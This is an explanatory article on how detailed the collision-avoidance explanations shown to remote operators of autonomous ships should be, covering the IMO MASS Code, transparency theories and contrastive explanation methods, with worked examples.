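# How much explanation remote operators of autonomous ships need: short go/no-go reasons and fuller accounts of trade-offs

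## What a remote operator decides and what an explanation can contain

An autonomous ship can run some or all of its functions without people on board controlling them. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, but MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes a growing number of successful trials. The *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes a Japanese programme that uses four vessels and two remote operation centres.

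A remote operation centre is a site away from the ship where people monitor it and can control it. The person on duty, the remote operator, may supervise one ship or several. Each ship's collision avoidance system is software that detects a risk of collision and plans a manoeuvre to avoid it. The operator may then have to accept the manoeuvre, reject it or take control.

To do any of that sensibly, the operator needs some explanation of why the system chose the manoeuvre. How detailed it should be is an open design question. A one-line reason takes seconds to read but gives the operator little to check. Comparing several routes gives the operator much more to check, but someone supervising three ships may not have time to read it all.

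### The work in a remote operation centre

Remote operators spend most of a watch monitoring position, speed, traffic and equipment on screens, with little to decide until something changes. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, call this remote supervision, as opposed to remote control, where the operator handles the ship in real time. Within supervision, they distinguish a backup operator, who keeps judging the incoming information and decides whether to step in, from a passive operator, who waits for the system to request help.

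Those two roles lead to different kinds of transfer. In a takeover, the person decides to take control, usually because something on the screen looks wrong, and a short answer may settle that suspicion. In a handover, the system asks the person to take control, and they may have spent the last ten minutes looking at another ship. A reason for the latest turn is of little use to someone who does not yet know what traffic is around. Simulator studies measure how long people need to catch up.

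Approving a manoeuvre is a narrower job. The system proposes a turn and the operator answers yes or no. Designers can also have the ship turn unless the operator objects within a set time. An operator who is still reading when the time runs out has then in effect approved the turn.

The slowest of these decisions is the review of a route hours before the ship sails it. The operator has time to compare alternatives, check the weather and ask a colleague. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) lets only the master approve the voyage plan and any change to it. The master may be on board or in the remote operation centre. The Code has no such approval step for individual collision-avoidance manoeuvres, so whether a person must approve each one depends on the concept of operations, the document in which the ship's owner sets out how people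 and software divide the work.

Navigation is also only part of the operator's job. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres (CMOROC)*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) that drew on more than 40 experts, lists navigation as one of six core processes. The others are voyage planning and control, cargo operations, engineering operations, maintenance, and malfunctions and emergencies. An operator may have to read an explanation of a turn while also dealing with a pump alarm.

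A deck officer on a bridge can look out of the window, hear a fog signal and feel the engine change note, while a remote operator gets only what sensors pick up and the data link carries, sometimes late or degraded. The collision rules require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times, as National Law Review (2026) notes in its account of recent US Coast Guard guidance, and in a remote centre both senses work through cameras and microphones. In *The MASS Code*, an opinion article, Ramidi (2026) adds two differences. First, one operator may supervise several ships, so a staffing ratio that works on a quiet day can fail when weather and faults affect those ships at the same time. Second, people who supervise reliable automation for long periods tend to lose track of the situation just when they have to act, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Ramidi offers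 no measurements, but the concern is familiar from other industries. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency covers part of it in training, where its *RO Competency Tables (O)* require operators to be able to identify what affects concentration, alertness and fatigue in a remote centre.

MCA's *RO Role Descriptor* assumes that remote operators hold recognised seagoing certificates, and IMO's Code sets the same minimum standard. Operators should therefore already know the collision rules, as officers on a bridge do. For them, two words such as "give way" can stand for a whole rule, which is not true for a student or a member of the public in an experiment.

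### One crossing encounter

The collision rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), distinguish three basic encounters between two ships under engine power that can see each other: overtaking, meeting head-on and crossing. When two such ships cross and risk colliding, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. It should act early, make a change large enough for the other ship to notice and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must at first keep its course and speed.

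Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour) in open water. A second ship is heading west at the same speed. It is 4.0 miles east and 4.4 miles north of the first, so it is about six miles away, off the starboard bow. The autonomous ship must give way if there is a risk of collision.

Navigators judge that risk with two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that will separate the ships if neither changes course or speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they have until then. Both follow from the position *r* and the velocity *v* of the second ship relative to the first:

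TCPA = −(*r* · *v*) / |*v*|²

CPA = |*r* + *v* × TCPA|

Relative to the autonomous ship, the other ship moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots. The first formula gives (4.0 × 12 + 4.4 × 12) / (12² + 12²) = 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. By then the other ship has moved 4.2 miles west and 4.2 miles south, which leaves it 0.2 miles west and 0.2 miles north of the autonomous ship. The CPA is just under 0.3 miles. If the company wants at least one mile in open water, the autonomous ship has to act.

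It could turn 30 degrees to starboard and pass behind the other ship at a distance of 1.8 miles. Holding that course for 20 minutes and then angling back to the planned track would delay it by about 5 minutes. Or it could slow to 8 knots, stay on its track and pass behind at 1.4 miles, with a delay of about 8 minutes. These figures treat turns and speed changes as instantaneous, which makes the second option look better than it is, since a heavy ship slows down gradually.

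Waiting reduces the passing distance. If the ship makes the same 30-degree turn ten minutes later, it passes at 1.1 miles, and if it turns fifteen minutes later, it passes at 0.7 miles. The COLREGs also permit the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is clearly not acting. A slow approval can therefore invalidate the prediction the operator is relying on.

### Two messages about the same turn

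A go/no-go justification is a minimal cause-and-effect reason that helps an operator accept or override one action quickly. For this encounter it might run to 15 words (an invented illustration, like every message below):

> Turn 30° to starboard: give way to ship crossing from starboard, otherwise CPA 0.3 miles.

A trade-off explanation is an account of what the chosen route gains and gives up against alternatives. An invented one of 57 words:

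> Turn 30° to starboard, passing astern of the crossing ship at 1.8 miles. This adds about 5 minutes. Slowing to 8 knots would keep the planned track but pass at 1.4 miles, add about 8 minutes and be harder to notice on the other ship's radar. Both distances assume that the other ship holds its course and speed.

At a reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the first message takes about 4 seconds to read and the second about 14. The ten-second difference hardly matters when the operator has 21 minutes. Checking takes longer, because the operator has to find the other ship on the chart, confirm that it is crossing and not overtaking, and look for a third vessel where their own ship is about to go. The second message gives the operator more to check. In a narrow channel with three minutes to closest approach, or with two other ships raising alarms, the extra reading and checking time could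 matter much more.

The longer message also omits the duty to give way, which is the reason for the manoeuvre. The 15-word message is therefore more useful to an operator checking whether the manoeuvre is lawful, but the operator needs the 57-word one to judge whether it is the best lawful option.

### Transparency is not explanation

Transparency means showing what the system perceives, is doing and plans to do. An explanation is information about why the system chose an action. A chart that shows every detected vessel, the planned track and the predicted CPA is highly transparent but may contain no explanation. Either message above would still be an explanation if it appeared alone on a blank screen, though it would provide almost no transparency.

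Writers on autonomous ships often treat transparency and explanation as the same thing. Zhang and colleagues use "automation transparency" as another name for explainable artificial intelligence, and they ask that a system present its decisions, the reasoning behind them and the alternative actions. That is a reasonable list of things to display, but combining them makes experiments hard to interpret. Showing the system's detections and showing its reasoning may help for different reasons, and a study that adds both at once cannot separate their effects.

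The two also expose different errors. If the ship's sensors miss a small fishing boat to starboard, the go/no-go message is still correct that there is a crossing ship and that the autonomous ship must give way to it, but it gives no hint of the boat. An operator who sees the system's detections laid over the camera picture might notice that the boat has no marker. If the system instead detects everything but mistakes an overtaking encounter for a crossing one, the markers all look right, but the stated reason reveals the mistake.

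### Depth has several dimensions

Explanation depth is how much reasoning an explanation gives. It is tempting to measure it in words, but the word count is a poor guide. Here is a third invented message, for the same crossing with a shoal and a ferry added:

> Starboard 30°: give way to crossing ship; shoal to port; ferry close astern.

At 13 words, this explanation is the shortest of the three. It gives separate reasons why the ship must move, why it does not turn left and why it does not simply slow down.

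| Invented message | Words | Separate reasons | Alternatives | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go justification | 15 | One: duty to give way, with the CPA as evidence of risk | Only doing nothing | None stated |
| Shoal and ferry | 13 | Three | Two ruled out by implication, without costs | None stated |
| Trade-off explanation | 57 | Three: distance, delay, visibility to the other ship | One, with its costs | One assumption |

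A contrastive explanation says why the system chose one manoeuvre over another, and researchers call the rejected option the foil. Slowing down is the foil in the trade-off message. A system can dismiss a foil with a brief reason, such as "shoal to port", or give its effects in miles and minutes. Only the second version lets an operator disagree about how much those effects matter, for instance because the ship is early and an eight-minute delay is acceptable.

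The 0.3-mile CPA is less precise than it looks, because it falls to almost zero if the other ship is making 11 knots rather than 12. The starboard turn still gives about 1.7 miles at the lower speed, so the error does not change the go/no-go answer, and a short message could omit this uncertainty without misleading the operator. The message would need to include it if the margin after the turn were thin, or if the other ship seemed likely to turn as well.

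The last dimension is the length of the causal chain. The full chain runs from radar echoes to a track, then to a predicted CPA, a risk of collision, the crossing rule and finally the turn. A go/no-go message starts near the end of this chain, with the links an operator usually wants. But if the radar has merged two vessels into one track, every later link follows correctly from a wrong track, and an operator who sees only the end of the chain cannot find the fault.

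A designer can lengthen an explanation by adding a reason, a foil, a margin of error or an earlier link in the causal chain, and each makes a different demand on the reader. An experiment that only compares short explanations with long ones is therefore too coarse.

### What the MASS Code says

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code on 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code applies to cargo ships and is non-mandatory, so its provisions use "should". In every mode of operation, a human master is responsible for the ship and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

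The section on human oversight and control, in the chapter on operational context, is the central passage on what operators need to know. Operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. IMO defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and projecting what comes next. The software chapter adds that the information should be accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous.

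None of the Code's 24 chapters sets a length or depth for explanations. The designer and the flag state that approves the ship decide what counts as "sufficient". Under the clause on explainability, software should be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes. The clause's stated purpose is for relevant personnel to understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. That fits a training course or an audit better than an on-screen message during an encounter.

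The rules for alerts come closer to specifying how much detail an explanation should contain. An alert should tell the operator enough to understand the consequences and choose an action, and where practicable one situation should produce only one alert. An audible alert should lead the operator to the right display, which then presents "upon request at least the cause" and related information for decision support. IMO wrote this layered design, with the warning first and the reason on request, for alerts and does not extend it to proposed manoeuvres, though a designer easily could.

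Explanations also serve investigators. The Code provides for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and the operator of the system should keep these logs for at least 30 days. A full causal chain can therefore be recorded without anyone having to read it during the watch.

These rules will change. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, although several delegations at the May session called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Before then, IMO plans an experience-building phase in which governments and companies apply the voluntary Code and report what happens. According to IMO, the working group ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for this phase. The committee passed that task to its next session, along with a reporting template that will specify which data to collect. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime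 Safety Committee* (2026), a circular letter to members, schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, neither the framework nor the template exists, and IMO has not decided whether anyone will have to record what operators saw before they approved or overrode a manoeuvre.

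## Theories of how much an operator needs to be told

The MASS Code leaves designers and flag states to decide what counts as sufficient information. The theories they can draw on come mostly from aviation, military robotics and the psychology of everyday explanation, and only a few researchers have adapted them to ships.

### Awareness of the traffic and awareness of the system

IMO's definition of situational awareness has the same three parts as a 1995 theory by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who calls them levels. In the crossing encounter, level 1 is perceiving the other ship's position, course and speed, level 2 is understanding that the autonomous ship must give way, and level 3 is projecting that the two will pass 0.3 miles apart. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara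 notes that people build this awareness over time and that projection depends on the two earlier levels.

The 15-word go/no-go justification for the crossing encounter includes information at every level: a ship to starboard, a duty to give way and a predicted distance. Most of the 57-word trade-off explanation is about level 3, with two possible futures to compare. Both leave out all traffic except that one ship.

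Endsley's theory concerns the surroundings, but a supervisor also has to know what the software is about to do. In a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues used Endsley's three levels to set out what an interface should show about an "agent", such as a military robot. Level 1 of their model is the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the predicted outcome, with the chance of success and any uncertainty. They count reasoning as part of transparency, so their level 2 is explanation in the narrower sense.

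Unlike Endsley's levels, Chen's do not have to build on one another. When time is short, Chen and colleagues suggest, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. For the crossing encounter that would be "turn 30° to starboard, pass astern at 1.8 miles", which lets the operator check that the result is safe but gives no reason for the turn. The go/no-go justification instead gives the duty to give way and the result of doing nothing, so the operator can check that the system has understood the encounter, but it omits how far apart the ships will be after the turn. Chen and colleagues offer their shortcut as an example, without evidence that operators decide well from it.

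The trade-off explanation is harder to assign to a level. Chen and colleagues, according to Bhaskara, list "trade-offs between alternatives" under level 2, beside risk, feasibility and resource limits. But the miles and minutes in a trade-off are predicted outcomes, and the assumption that the other ship holds its course is an uncertainty, so both belong to level 3. The long message therefore draws on all three levels, and so does the short one. The model works well as a checklist of kinds of information, but the number of levels a message draws on does not measure the depth of its explanation.

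### Layers for a collision avoidance system

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Engineers can use the model to decide which stages to automate. In a 2023 talk, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe of DNV, a company that sets and checks technical standards for ships, used the same model to help decide which information to show a supervisor. The ship version renames the stages condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control.

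The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes how van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information a supervisor might need. The resulting list was not prioritised. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) warn that showing everything on the list at once would probably overload people, while showing single items might hide how the system reached its decision. They propose starting with the planning layer, because a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, followed by the analysis behind the plan and then the detections behind the analysis.

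The illustration is a radar screen showing a head-on encounter. The planning layer draws the ship's intended track for the next three steps of six minutes each, marks the ship "GW" for give way and lists its current and next actions, so an operator can see that a 12-degree turn to starboard is coming. The analysis layer marks the ship on a collision course in red and another ship that matters during the manoeuvre in orange. It also labels the type of encounter and draws a ring around the autonomous ship to show where it could go in the next six minutes. The detection layer circles every target and adds the status of the sensors. Two licensed navigators, one with 5 years of experience and one with 19, reviewed the displays by talking through five traffic situations.

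A go/no-go justification covers the planning layer and a little of the analysis layer. It is slightly fuller than the team's own minimum, which gives "GW" as its only reason. A trade-off explanation does not clearly fit in any layer. Selecting a decision means choosing among options, but the planning layer shows only the chosen one. The ring in the analysis layer shows where else the ship could go, but not the effects of going there. To explain trade-offs, a designer would have to add the rejected manoeuvres and their effects.

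| Layer | Go/no-go justification | Trade-off explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, level 1: state, goals, proposed action | The turn | The turn |
| Chen, level 2: reasoning and constraints | Duty to give way | Comparison with slowing down |
| Chen, level 3: predicted outcome and uncertainty | CPA if the ship does nothing | Distance and delay for both options, one assumption |
| Van de Merwe, planning | The turn and "give way" | The turn, plus an alternative missing from the team's display |
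| Van de Merwe, analysis | Crossing ship and CPA | Predicted distances and delays |
| Van de Merwe, detection | No sensor data | No sensor data |

In this scheme, a deeper explanation goes further back along the causal chain towards the sensors, whereas a trade-off explanation compares the decision with alternatives. Neither invented message reaches the detection layer, and adding more detail about alternative routes would not change that.

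The backwards order is a sensible guess about what supervisors want first. The team calls it plausible and planned an experiment to test the layers.

### What people want when they ask why

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews social science research on how people explain things to each other. Miller finds that people explain an event by selecting some of its causes, and rarely if ever expect to hear the complete cause. They also ask why an event happened instead of some other outcome they have in mind, and a good explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes.

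Selection seems to support one-line reasons. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning software, takes it to mean giving only relevant details, "in some sense minimal". Contrast seems to support comparing routes, though a comparison can be shorter than a full causal account. Miller and colleagues make this point in *Explainable AI* (2017), following the philosopher Peter Lipton: to explain why one thing happened rather than another, it is enough to know how the two cases differ.

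The crossing encounter makes a fair test, because an operator could have at least three foils in mind:

- Why turn, rather than carry on? Carrying on gives a CPA of 0.3 miles. The go/no-go justification already contains this answer, so it is a contrastive explanation with doing nothing as the foil.
- Why turn, rather than slow down? Slowing down passes closer, takes about three minutes longer and is harder for the other ship to notice.
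- Why starboard, rather than port? A 30-degree turn to port would also clear the other ship, by about 1.3 miles. But it would take the autonomous ship across the other's bow, which the COLREGs tell a give-way vessel to avoid if circumstances allow.

Each answer is short and gives a different reason. An operator who was wondering about a turn to port learns nothing useful from 57 words about slowing down. Miller's account therefore supports a short comparison with the alternative the operator has in mind much more strongly than a long comparison with one the software picked.

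The software then has to identify that alternative. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* treats any plan the person might have expected as an implicit foil, which requires a model of what the person believes. Alternatively, a display can offer several manoeuvres and explain how each compares with the proposed one, as *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) does for ships. In a handover there may be no foil, because the operator has not yet formed an expectation to contrast with the turn.

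A bigger problem with using Miller's findings to set explanation depth is that they describe what people expect from an explanation, and Miller says that people select causes in a biased way. That bias may be harmless in everyday conversation, but a supervisor has to find mistakes, and software that reports only the causes it weighted most heavily will tend to omit the one it wrongly ignored. The findings are a better guide to what operators will find natural to read than to what will help them catch an error.

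### Fitting the explanation to the reader

Researchers on autonomous vessels also took up the idea that explanations should suit the listener. An Aalto University seminar programme (2019) lists *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels*, by Glomsrud and colleagues at DNV GL (now DNV). *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023), which uses an autonomous ferry as its example, credits them with the view that explanations are a human need and that explainable AI is one effective way to make complex autonomous systems understandable to their target users.

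If explanations meet a need, the right one depends on who needs it and when. A remote operator's role, alertness and available time all matter. A backup operator who has watched the encounter develop may want only the reason for the turn. The same person, startled by an alarm near the end of a quiet night watch, probably needs the traffic picture first.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) offers a rough rule for when self-driving cars should explain their decisions. Safety-critical information in real time needs an explanation immediately, within milliseconds to seconds, while explanations of longer-term decisions or a finished trip can come later. Ships usually allow minutes, so the car timescale does not apply, but urgent explanations should still come first. Under this rule, operators would get the go/no-go reason during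 an encounter and the explanation of trade-offs during the route review.

Veitch and Alsos (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, fit the explanation to the role of the person receiving it. Their main example is milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology designed for a 100-metre canal crossing in Trondheim. They argue that developers need to see the ship's models and sensor data. Passengers need to know that the ferry detects and avoids other objects, and comparing it to a lift helps them use it. Operators need to know the ferry's current state and intention, what the AI controls and what the human controls, and when to intervene.

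Neither invented message includes that control boundary. An operator supervising three ships might need a line such as "turn starts in four minutes unless you object" more than a second reason, even though the line gives no reason itself.

Veitch and Alsos also hold that people can use AI successfully without knowing its inner workings. This principle rules out only some kinds of detailed explanation. An operator doesn't need to know how the planner searched for routes to judge whether slowing down would be better than turning. The principle fits less well when an operator faces a merged radar track, because they need to know something about how the system detects ships. Veitch and Alsos based their account on examples of design work at their own university, and it offers a way to think about users' needs but doesn't measure how well operators decide.

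### The argument for more reasoning

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for depth is:

1. A collision avoidance system sometimes proposes a wrong or poor manoeuvre.
2. Some of these errors show in the system's reasoning but not in the manoeuvre itself.
3. An operator who sees the reasoning can recognise the error in time and has the means to correct it.
4. Therefore, showing more of the reasoning lets operators catch more errors.

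The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust in an unreliable system, so an explanation fails if it raises operators' trust in every proposal, good or bad. They also list an outcome in which the operator rightly rejects a bad proposal but replaces it with another bad one. Trade-off explanations have an advantage here because they give the operator a second manoeuvre with its consequences already worked out.

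Reviews give the argument some support. Zhang and colleagues conclude from 100 studies that reasons, the weights given to different factors, uncertainty and ranked alternatives all improve understanding and help people calibrate their trust. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that task performance consistently improved across the group's studies as agents became more transparent. Operators who understand a system better may still not catch a bad turn in time, and Zhang and colleagues call for trials that measure how promptly operators take over.

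The second premise seems the weakest. It holds only if the displayed reasons match the calculation that produced the turn. If software composes a plausible reason afterwards, the operator may check that reason, find it sound and approve a manoeuvre that was calculated on a different basis. The premise also fails when a boat goes undetected, because the reasoning then leaves it out.

### The argument for less

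The opposing case runs:

1. Operators have limited attention and, during an encounter, limited time.
2. Reading and checking the system's reasoning uses up some of both, leaving less for the traffic and for other ships.
3. A detailed and coherent account can make a proposal look as if someone has already checked it, so operators look less for themselves.
4. Therefore, beyond some point, more reasoning delays decisions and lets more errors through.

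Chen and colleagues accept the second premise. They expect workload to rise with the amount of information, and suggest having software do the difficult calculations to limit the increase. Van de Merwe, drawing on Endsley's later work, adds that operators can miss important information among irrelevant details.

The evidence Bhaskara reviewed only partly supports this conclusion. In five experiments, people supervised or directed simulated military vehicles, robots or soldiers. Showing them the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, and adding still more information sometimes made it worse. But participants did not report a higher workload, which weakens the claim that the extra reading does the harm. In one experiment, an agent recommended that a convoy change route because of dense fog, and the fullest version of the message added only the age of the fog report. The experimenters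 thought this detail created ambiguity, since it is unclear whether an hour-old report should strengthen or weaken the advice. A few words that operators cannot interpret may therefore harm performance more than a long but clear comparison.

Separate research addresses the third premise, about passive acceptance. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied how the amount of information affects complacency. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, noticed a tendency towards passive decisions after adding transparency layers to a ship display. But short messages could have the same effect, because an operator who gets one line with nothing to check may approve it out of habit. The argument therefore needs evidence that longer explanations lead to more passive acceptance than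 short ones.

### What would count against each argument

Overall accuracy is a poor test of explanations because it can rise while the operator catches fewer bad proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 90 right proposals and 10 wrong ones. With short reasons, an operator accepts 80 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions. With long explanations, the operator accepts 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, making 89 correct decisions but stopping one bad manoeuvre instead of four.

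Chen and colleagues suggest analysing such decisions with signal detection theory, which separates the two kinds of acceptance. The hit rate *H* is the share of right proposals that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong ones. A standard measure of how well the operator tells them apart is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A value of zero means that the operator accepts right and wrong proposals equally often. In the example, *H* rises from 89% to 98% and *F* from 60% to 90%, so *d*′ falls from about 1.0 to 0.7. The long explanations made the operator more agreeable and less discerning.

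The case for showing operators more reasoning would be much weaker if operators with ample time accepted wrong manoeuvres just as often with the reasoning on screen as without it, even when the reasoning revealed the error. The case for showing less would be weaker if operators supervising several ships under time pressure caught more errors with the fuller account, still decided in time and stayed just as aware of other traffic.

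Slower decisions alone would not be evidence against fuller explanations, because the turn in the crossing encounter can wait ten minutes and still meet the company's one-mile minimum. Operators' stated preference for one format would also be weak evidence that it works better, since people can like an explanation that leads them to approve a bad turn.

Both arguments can be right about different tasks. A fuller explanation can help in a route review and hurt in a narrow channel. The arguments conflict only when they concern the same operator, decision and time limit. To test them against each other, researchers have to include some wrong proposals and control how long people have to answer.

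## How software turns a planned manoeuvre into a short reason or a trade-off account

The messages about the crossing encounter were written by hand, but on a real ship, software has to produce such messages from what the collision avoidance system has computed. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, by Jose, Madsen and colleagues, describes one way to do this, which four experienced officers tried. The software compares the chosen manoeuvre with a rejected one and reports the chosen one's largest single advantage.

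### The planner and its costs

The method needs a planner that scores its options. Jose and colleagues used a design from *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016), which chooses from a short list of candidate manoeuvres. Each candidate applies a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise follow. The original version has 52 candidates, including carrying on as before, which combine 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard, with four engine settings, from normal speed to full reverse. The planner simulates each candidate and repeats the search about every five seconds. In the simplest case, it assumes that other ships continue in a straight line.

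In Jose and colleagues' version, the total cost of a candidate path τ in a situation *S* is a plain sum:

φ(*S*, τ) = Σ *f*(*S*, τ), taken over seven costs *f*

The planner chooses τ\*, the path with the lowest total. The seven costs are:

- the risk of collision with moving vessels
- failure to comply with the COLREGs
- a "transition" cost, which belongs with the rule costs
- deviation from the autopilot's speed, and from its course (two costs)
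- change from the previous speed, and from the previous course (two costs)

Because the total is a sum, software can report how much each term contributed. Many planners do not allow this, and a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to rudder commands has no separate terms to report.

### From seven numbers to one sentence

The software begins by picking a foil, the rejected option for comparison. One foil is always the nominal path, on which the ship carries on as the autopilot intended. The other has a trait that a navigator would recognise: a port turn, a starboard turn, a lower speed, or a path closer to or farther from the original route. The software discards every candidate without the trait and keeps the cheapest of the rest:

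τ_alt = the path with the lowest φ(*S*, τ) among those with the trait

Using the best alternative makes the comparison fair, since almost any starboard turn looks good beside the worst possible port turn. In the prototype, the researchers picked a trait for each scenario by hand. The operator could make that choice instead.

Next, the software finds the costs on which the chosen path τ\* beats the foil τ′:

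*F*_exp = { *f* : *f*(*S*, τ\*) < *f*(*S*, τ′) }

It keeps only the one with the largest gain:

*f*_exp = the *f* in *F*_exp for which *f*(*S*, τ′) − *f*(*S*, τ\*) is largest

A cost of 10 means nothing to a navigator, so the last step replaces the cost that produces the largest gain with a measure navigators understand. Collision risk becomes a CPA distance, a rule cost becomes the number of a COLREGs rule, and a deviation cost becomes a change in speed or course. The software puts this measure into a fixed text template. The published mapping has no measure for the two costs of changing from the previous speed or course, so the software has nothing to insert if one of those produces the largest gain.

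The explanation also has to arrive before the ship turns. The software therefore simulates the ship and the surrounding traffic five seconds ahead, reruns the planner on the predicted situation, and repeats. Ten minutes' warning would take 120 of these steps. The simulation stops when the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, which triggers the explanation, or when it reaches a time limit, beyond which the predictions become less reliable.

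The operator is then reading a prediction of the turn the planner will choose later. If the other ship changes speed in the meantime, the real planner may choose a different manoeuvre, and an approval given five minutes earlier may no longer apply. The two penalties for changing course and speed make the planner less likely to switch, but they do not rule it out.

### A head-on encounter in numbers

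Suppose two ships under engine power meet head-on, with the other ship slightly to starboard of the autonomous ship's bow. COLREGs Rule 14 tells both to turn to starboard. Because of the other ship's position, the autonomous ship needs a 45-degree turn to clear it to starboard but only 30 degrees to port. These invented costs leave out four items that are equal for both turns:

| Cost | Starboard 45° (chosen) | Port 30° (foil) | Effect of choosing starboard |
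|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 3 | Gain of 1 |
| Rule breach | 0 | 10 | Gain of 10 |
| Course deviation | 6 | 4 | Loss of 2 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | Net gain of 9 |

The method finds two gains, keeps the larger and reports only the rule breach. Its message might be:

> Starboard turn, not port: a port turn would breach COLREGs Rule 14.

This is a good go/no-go justification. It gives the operator one claim to check, and checking it takes a look at the chart. A trade-off explanation would also have to report the loss:

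> The planned turn is 45° to starboard, not 30° to port, because a port turn would breach Rule 14 and pass slightly closer to the other vessel. The starboard turn takes the ship 15° further off its course.

The software already has everything it needs for the second message. Write *G* for the sum of all gains and *L* for the sum of all losses. Then

φ(*S*, τ′) − φ(*S*, τ\*) = *G* − *L*

which here is 17 − 8 = 11 − 2 = 9. The short and the long message come from the same subtraction, and the short one simply leaves most of it out.

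### What a list of gains leaves out

Jose and colleagues define an explanation by its gains alone. The consequences below are not theirs, but they follow from the formulas.

A reason that lists only gains explains why the planner made its choice but leaves out what the ship gave up. In the head-on encounter this hardly matters, because the loss is small and no sensible operator would break Rule 14 to save 15 degrees. It matters more when the alternatives are close. A second foil could be a gentler turn of 30 degrees to starboard, which is also lawful, with a collision risk of 6 and a course deviation of 2.7, for a total of 8.7. The chosen turn is 4 better on collision risk and 3.3 worse on deviation, so it wins by only 0.7. The method would correctly report that the 45-degree turn passes farther from the other ship, but the operator would not know that the planner had almost chosen the 30-degree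 turn.

The method can also find a reason for any choice, unless the two paths tie on every cost. The chosen path always has the lowest total cost, so *G* can't be smaller than *L* and there is at least one gain to report. This is true even if the planner's picture of the traffic is wrong, so an operator can't take the presence of a reason as a sign that the manoeuvre is sound.

The largest gain does not always justify the choice either. If a path gained 3 on collision risk and 3 on speed but lost 5 on course deviation, it would win by 1, yet neither gain alone would outweigh the loss. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for learned controllers, reward difference explanation, which compares two actions on each type of reward. A more compact version, minimal sufficient explanation, keeps the smallest set of gains that together outweigh all the losses.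 For the head-on encounter, that set contains only the gain on the rule breach, since 10 exceeds 2, so a one-line reason is sufficient. In the 3-3-5 case it contains both gains, so the message has to be longer. A designer could use this test to choose the length of the message for each encounter. The losses would still need their own line if the operator is to see them.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, add the losses to the template. In their example, a robot delivers packages in an office building and tries to keep travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas low. The robot explains how much better an alternative route would be on one objective, how much worse it would be on others, and that the improvement is not worth the deterioration. For the head-on encounter, the explanation would be "a port turn would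 stay 15° closer to course, but would breach Rule 14".

They also choose foils differently. For each objective, their software solves the planning problem again, requiring that objective to improve by a set amount. It keeps only Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Every foil therefore has an advantage over the chosen plan. A foil picked by trait might not, since a port turn, for example, could be riskier, unlawful and longer, leaving no trade-off to explain. If the chosen plan is already the best possible on some objective, the robot's explanation includes that fact.

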